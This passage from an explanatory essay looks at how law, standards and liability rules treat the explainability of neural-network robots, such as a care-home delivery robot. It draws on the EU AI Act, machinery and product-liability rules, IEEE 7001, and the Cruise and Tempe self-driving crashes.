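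A nurse could meet all of these conditions without learning why the robot turned back. She would need to know that it sometimes abandons a delivery, notice when it does, and be able to send it out again or switch it off. "Interpreting the output" is also ambiguous when the output is a movement. It could mean recognising that the robot is on its way back, for which a legible turn is enough, or knowing why it turned back, a requirement few VLAs could meet.

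These duties would cover the care-home robot only if its AI counts as high-risk. For products, this means that the product needs outside assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component by excluding systems that serve only convenience, automation or better performance. However, a component still counts if its failure would endanger health or safety, and a VLA that moves a heavy machine among frail people might well meet that test.

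Medical devices stayed on the list of products to which the Act applies in full, so Articles 13 and 14 will apply directly to high-risk surgical robots from 2 August 2028. Models already on sale by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly.

Only one article gives individuals a right to an explanation, and it does not help the nurse. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask a deployer for the main elements of a decision based on a high-risk system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right applies only to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Steptoe, another law firm, notes that it excludes safety components in road traffic and other critical infrastructure. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the right's starting date as 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify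 the listed systems as high-risk now start on 2 December 2027.

The Omnibus also shows that legislators are reluctant to promise that people will understand AI. It rewrote a general duty on AI literacy so that companies must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

### Standards for robots and aircraft

Technical standards turn broad legal requirements into details that an engineer can check. ISO 10218:2025, the main standard for industrial robots, includes requirements for stopping functions, speed limits, contact forces and instructions. It does not require a robot to give reasons for its movements. It also excludes robots that serve the public, so a care home would refer to ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition covers personal care robots.

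The standards' approach to reliability explains why certifiers prefer simple components. A common target for a robot's safety function is less than one dangerous failure per million hours. For a circuit of relays and switches, engineers can calculate the rate from the known failure rates of the parts. For a neural network, they would have to observe it. By the same calculation as for the 59 clean trials, they would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure to support that target with 95% confidence:

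3,000,000 hours / (100 robots × 8 hours a day) = 3,750 days

A trial with a hundred robots would take more than ten years, and it would have to start again whenever the maker retrained the network. Explaining a single movement would not shorten the trial, but a scanner that stops the robot regardless of what the network does makes it unnecessary for the hazard the scanner guards against.

ISO 25785-1, the standard for industrial robots that have to balance actively, is still a draft, so nobody can certify a humanoid against a finished version. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection that makers will ship around 82,000 humanoids in 2026, up from about 2,500 in 2024. Sárosi also found that key safety standards lag behind the technology.

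Aviation comes closer to what Billard and colleagues describe. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets explainability objectives for anyone seeking approval. One group is for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, who need to know how the system came to behave as it did. The other is for people such as pilots, who need an explanation that is clear, relevant to their task and early enough to act on. The applicant first identifies which outputs need an explanation, so not everything the system does has to be explained.

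EASA's objectives also cover whether the explanation itself is reliable, more directly than any other rule described here. They are guidance for systems that assist or work with people, and do not yet form a complete set of binding rules. The Omnibus leaves aviation's own approval system in place, but requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components.

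Aviation may be a poor model for the care home in how much a designer can assume users will understand. Pilots train for years and use the same few displays every day, whereas a care home robot may be used by an agency nurse hired for one night.

### Grading a robot's transparency

IEEE 7001-2021, the finished version of the P7001 draft, is the only one of these standards devoted entirely to transparency. It sets levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Winfield and colleagues described the levels for users in their account of the draft:

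- Level 0: no transparency.
- Level 1: a manual that describes how the robot behaves in typical situations.
- Level 2: interactive training, such as a simulator in which users can rehearse.
- Level 3: a brief explanation, on request, of what the robot has just done.
- Level 4: an answer, on request, to what the robot would do in a given situation.
- Level 5: a continuous explanation that adapts to the user and the circumstances.

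For a visitor who meets the robot in the corridor, the lower levels include a notice that the machine is autonomous and collects data. For investigators, the scale rises from basic recordings towards logs that also contain the reasons for the robot's decisions.

The care-home robot would reach level 2 for users if it came with a manual and a simulator, and level 3 if it also had a "Why did you do that?" button. An assessor can test for level 3 by pressing the button, but the robot would pass even if it answered "The resident was asleep" when the real cause was the yellow sign. A care home could still use the standard in its contract, requiring level 4 for nurses and a high level for investigators, and add its own figures for how often answers must be true and understood.

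The table shows what each set of rules asks for and whether it would apply to the nurse's robot.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Log | Instructions | Override or stop | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027; covers the robot | Safety-related decisions, if self-evolving | Yes | Yes | Where relevant, for planned actions, if self-evolving |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Equivalent rules due by 2 August 2028; may cover the robot | Yes, with Article 12 | Yes | Yes | Where applicable, information that helps explain the output |
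| AI Act, Article 86 | Does not cover the robot | No | No | No | Main elements of certain decisions about people |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Published; industrial robots only | Not of reasons | Yes | Yes | No |
| EASA guidance | Guidance; aviation only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, where the task needs one |
| IEEE 7001-2021 | Published; voluntary | For investigators | Level 1 for users | No | Level 3 and above for users |

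### How driverless cars won approval

Driverless taxis are the best counterexample to Billard and colleagues' claim, because they can easily kill someone and their software depends heavily on neural networks. The US federal government does not approve vehicles before they are sold. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the safety standards, and the states decide who may operate them without a driver.

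Under California's 2018 rules, a company had to specify the roads and conditions in which its car could drive itself, and certify that the car could not drive itself outside them. The company also needed a link to a remote operator, a plan for dealing with the police, a summary of its testing, and a recorder that kept at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision. In August 2023, the state's Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo and Cruise, the two leading companies, to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour.

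None of this required the companies to explain why their networks chose a particular movement. California did ask companies to report each year every occasion when a test car's automated system handed over control or the test driver took it, and to give the cause. But a typical entry gave the cause in a phrase, such as an error of perception. The nurse would learn little about the robot's reasoning from a similar note that it had misjudged the corridor.

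The approval did not rest on statistical proof of safety either. American drivers are involved in about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars do no worse, a company would need them to drive roughly 240 million miles without a death. Waymo's had covered about seven million miles by the end of October 2023. The evidence became much stronger after approval. Over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, Waymo's own researchers counted 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than they would expect from human drivers in the same places.

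European regulators have asked for more documents, but they too have approved cars without an explanation of each decision. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways. It requires an approved car to record when the system switches on, prompts the driver to take over, or starts an emergency manoeuvre. These records give investigators the events and their times, but investigators need other sources to find the reasons.

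In some ways, the comparison with cars makes robots seem easier to certify than they are. A car does one job, on roads with written rules and lane markings, and insurers and police have recorded human crashes for decades. Nobody has comparable figures for how often care assistants knock residents over or forget their water, so a care home could not easily define "as safe as a person".

Cruise's history also shows that regulators can start asking for explanations after a failure. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Consultants later found that the car had mistaken the collision for a side impact and had lost track of where she was.

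California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. It found the cars unsafe for public operation and said the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the state, Cruise had not at first shown officials the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. General Motors, Cruise's owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Billard and colleagues' claim is therefore wrong about first approval, at least for cars. It is more accurate about what happens after a serious accident, when a company that can't or won't say what went wrong may lose its permission to operate.

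### The crash in Tempe

The most thorough public investigation of such a failure concerns an Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing. The car was driving itself, with a safety operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, used the car's records to reconstruct the seconds before the crash.

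The car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was roughly 100 metres away. It switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it did not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing.

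The software detected 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait for one second in such cases, to avoid braking hard at false alarms. It began to slow the car and sounded a warning 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for either to help.

This is a full explanation because it identifies causes that engineers could change and the difference those changes would make. The NTSB could give it because the software consisted of separate parts that passed each other named, timestamped results, such as "bicycle". A VLA that turned the same images directly into steering would leave no such record. Investigators would have the images and the movements, and would have to find the cause by changing the images and rerunning the network, as the care home's engineers did with the yellow sign.

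But the software was only part of the NTSB's explanation. It said the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight of test cars. Even a perfect explanation of the car's network would have included none of this. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber, and a court later sentenced the operator to probation.

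Fiazza and Fiorini describe how regulation can produce this kind of arrangement. They note that regulators accept a surgeon's decisions by default but require proof that a machine's decisions are safe, sometimes allowing it several orders of magnitude less error. A maker can avoid having to provide that proof by formally leaving the decision to a person, even one who cannot check it. This looks like human oversight, but it mostly determines in advance who will be blamed.

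### What regulators can do without an explanation

One option for a regulator that can't get a reliable explanation is to allow the robot to do only part of the job, as California did when it limited autonomous cars to particular roads and conditions. A care-home robot might be allowed to carry water but not medicine, and be kept out of corridors with wet-floor signs until its maker has corrected the fault. These restrictions work only if the robot can reliably recognise when they apply. It is easy to keep a robot out of a corridor marked on its map, but harder to keep it away from "any unusual obstacle".

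Human supervision is the usual next step. For self-driving machines such as the care-home robot, the Machinery Regulation provides, where relevant, for a supervisor who can receive information from a distance, stop and restart the machine, or send it to a safe place. Yet the same ergonomics section that requires reasons also requires makers to avoid monitoring that takes long concentration. Fiazza and Fiorini therefore propose that the robot alert the supervisor when something may be going wrong and provide the facts needed to check it. The Tempe operator received no such alert until a fifth of a second before the crash.

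Outside assessment can replace some of what an explanation would provide, because assessors can demand test results that an operator will never see. Fiazza and Fiorini want assessors to check more than they do now. Assessors would verify that everyone can know in advance which default behaviour the robot will fall back on in each kind of error, and that a separate method, based on explicit knowledge, checks conclusions the robot has drawn from data. They would also examine the logs, which should show what the robot decided and told the surgeon, and when.

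A VLA could meet the first of these conditions if a simple program handled errors, but it would fail Fiazza and Fiorini's broader demand that every level of the system be interpretable. Their requirement to log what the robot communicates is easy to meet and would matter in the care home. If the robot told the nurse that the resident was asleep, an investigator would need a record of both that statement and the turn.

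In 2017, Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record what the robot senses, what it does and relevant parts of its internal state. They later worked with colleagues on mock investigations, including one of an imagined accident in which a woman who lives with an assistance robot is found on the floor. Their method combines the recorder's data with interviews, since witnesses know things that the robot's sensors miss.

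For a VLA, the most valuable record is one that lets engineers run the same moment again. They need the images, the instruction, the robot's own state, the starting noise and the exact version of the weights. Suppose the robot has three cameras, reads a 224-by-224-pixel colour image from each twice a second, and works eight hours a day. At one byte per number, the images take up

150,528 × 3 × 2 = 903,168 bytes a second

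or about 9.5 terabytes a year without compression, which fits on a single large hard drive. The noise takes up almost no space if the robot stores the number from which its software generates it. The weights of a model like Rho take up about ten gigabytes, and the maker has to store them only once per version.

Cost is therefore a weak reason not to keep a replayable record. Privacy is a stronger one, because the recorder would film frail people in their bedrooms and bathrooms all day. A care home could keep only the minutes around a stop, an abandoned task or a complaint, but engineers would then lose the ordinary runs they need for comparison. A recorder also provides only the evidence for an explanation, and someone still has to think of a test such as erasing the sign.

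If these measures are not enough, a regulator can refuse permission or withdraw it. Refusal is reasonable when a failure could kill someone, no simple component can prevent it, and the maker can't show that it has corrected the cause. Refusal would be excessive for a robot that sometimes returns without delivering the water, provided that somebody tells the nurse.

### Who pays when nobody can explain the injury

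Suppose the robot suddenly turns round beside the yellow sign, and a resident walking behind it falls and breaks her hip. Under the EU's old product liability law, she would have had to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her fall. That could have meant paying experts to explain a network that its maker doesn't understand.

The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes this easier for her. It treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The resident still has to prove her injury and, in principle, the defect and the causal link, but she gets help in three stages.

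She can first ask the court to order the maker to disclose evidence, once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible. Disclosure could give her access to recordings that the Machinery Regulation reserves for authorities. The court can also require the maker to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, where proportionate. If the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the robot was defective.

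The court also presumes a defect if she shows that the robot broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, or that an obvious malfunction caused the injury. If the robot had run into her at full speed, she would probably need no further evidence of a defect. An abrupt turn is less clearly a malfunction, since robots sometimes have good reasons to turn.

The last stage covers products that are too complex to explain. If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove a defect or its link to her injury, she has to show only that it is likely. The court must then presume it. The directive's introduction gives the example of a causal link that she could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. It adds that she need not explain the system's characteristics to show that her difficulties are excessive.

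The maker can rebut the presumption, and an explanation of the robot's behaviour helps it do so. If its engineers can replay the turn and show that the robot was avoiding a child who had run into the corridor, the maker may win. If they can say only that the network produced the turn, the maker has little evidence to counter hers. The directive does not require robots to be intelligible, but when one is not, it moves much of the cost from the injured person to the company that sold the robot.

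The incentive has limits. An investigation may reveal the defect that the resident alleges, so a maker might prefer not to look too closely. In many countries, a maker can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Courts will have to decide whether that defence covers a fault hidden among billions of weights. The defence should be hard to use for the yellow sign fault, since the maker could have found it by driving the robot past a yellow sign.

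The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm, such as death, injury and damage to property, so a resident who goes thirsty for an hour has no claim under it. Claims that a care home ignored warnings or left too few nurses on duty fall under national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to ease the burden of proof in such fault-based claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

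### Evidence that would settle the question

Laws show what regulators demand, but not whether the demand is justified. Researchers could test whether certification needs intelligibility by planting faults in robots and seeing which assessors find them. They might train one robot to treat pale obstacles as floor, and another to let go of a cup whenever a telephone rings. Two groups of assessors would examine the same robots with the same test records and safety limits, but one group would also get explanations that had passed the faithfulness tests described earlier.

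If assessors find 60% of the faults without explanations and 80% with them, each group would have to judge about 80 faults for the study to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Some of the robots should have no planted fault, because assessors who reject every robot would otherwise score well. If the explanations did not help, regulators could focus on limits and trials instead.

A second experiment would test Billard and colleagues' view that makers must be able to explain failures and correct them. Researchers would collect real failures, such as the turn at the wet-floor sign, and assign them at random to two teams of engineers with the same time and budget. One team would trace the cause of each failure before repairing the network. The other would add recordings of the failure, paired with the right behaviour, to the training data and retrain the network without looking for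 the cause.

Both repaired robots would then face new variations. A robot that had learned to ignore yellow signs might still turn back at a white laundry bag if it had been reacting to brightness all along. If repairs based on a traced cause prevented more repeat failures than retraining alone, regulators would have good reason to require that the cause be found before a robot goes back to work. If retraining alone did just as well, they could let a robot return once it had passed the new trials.
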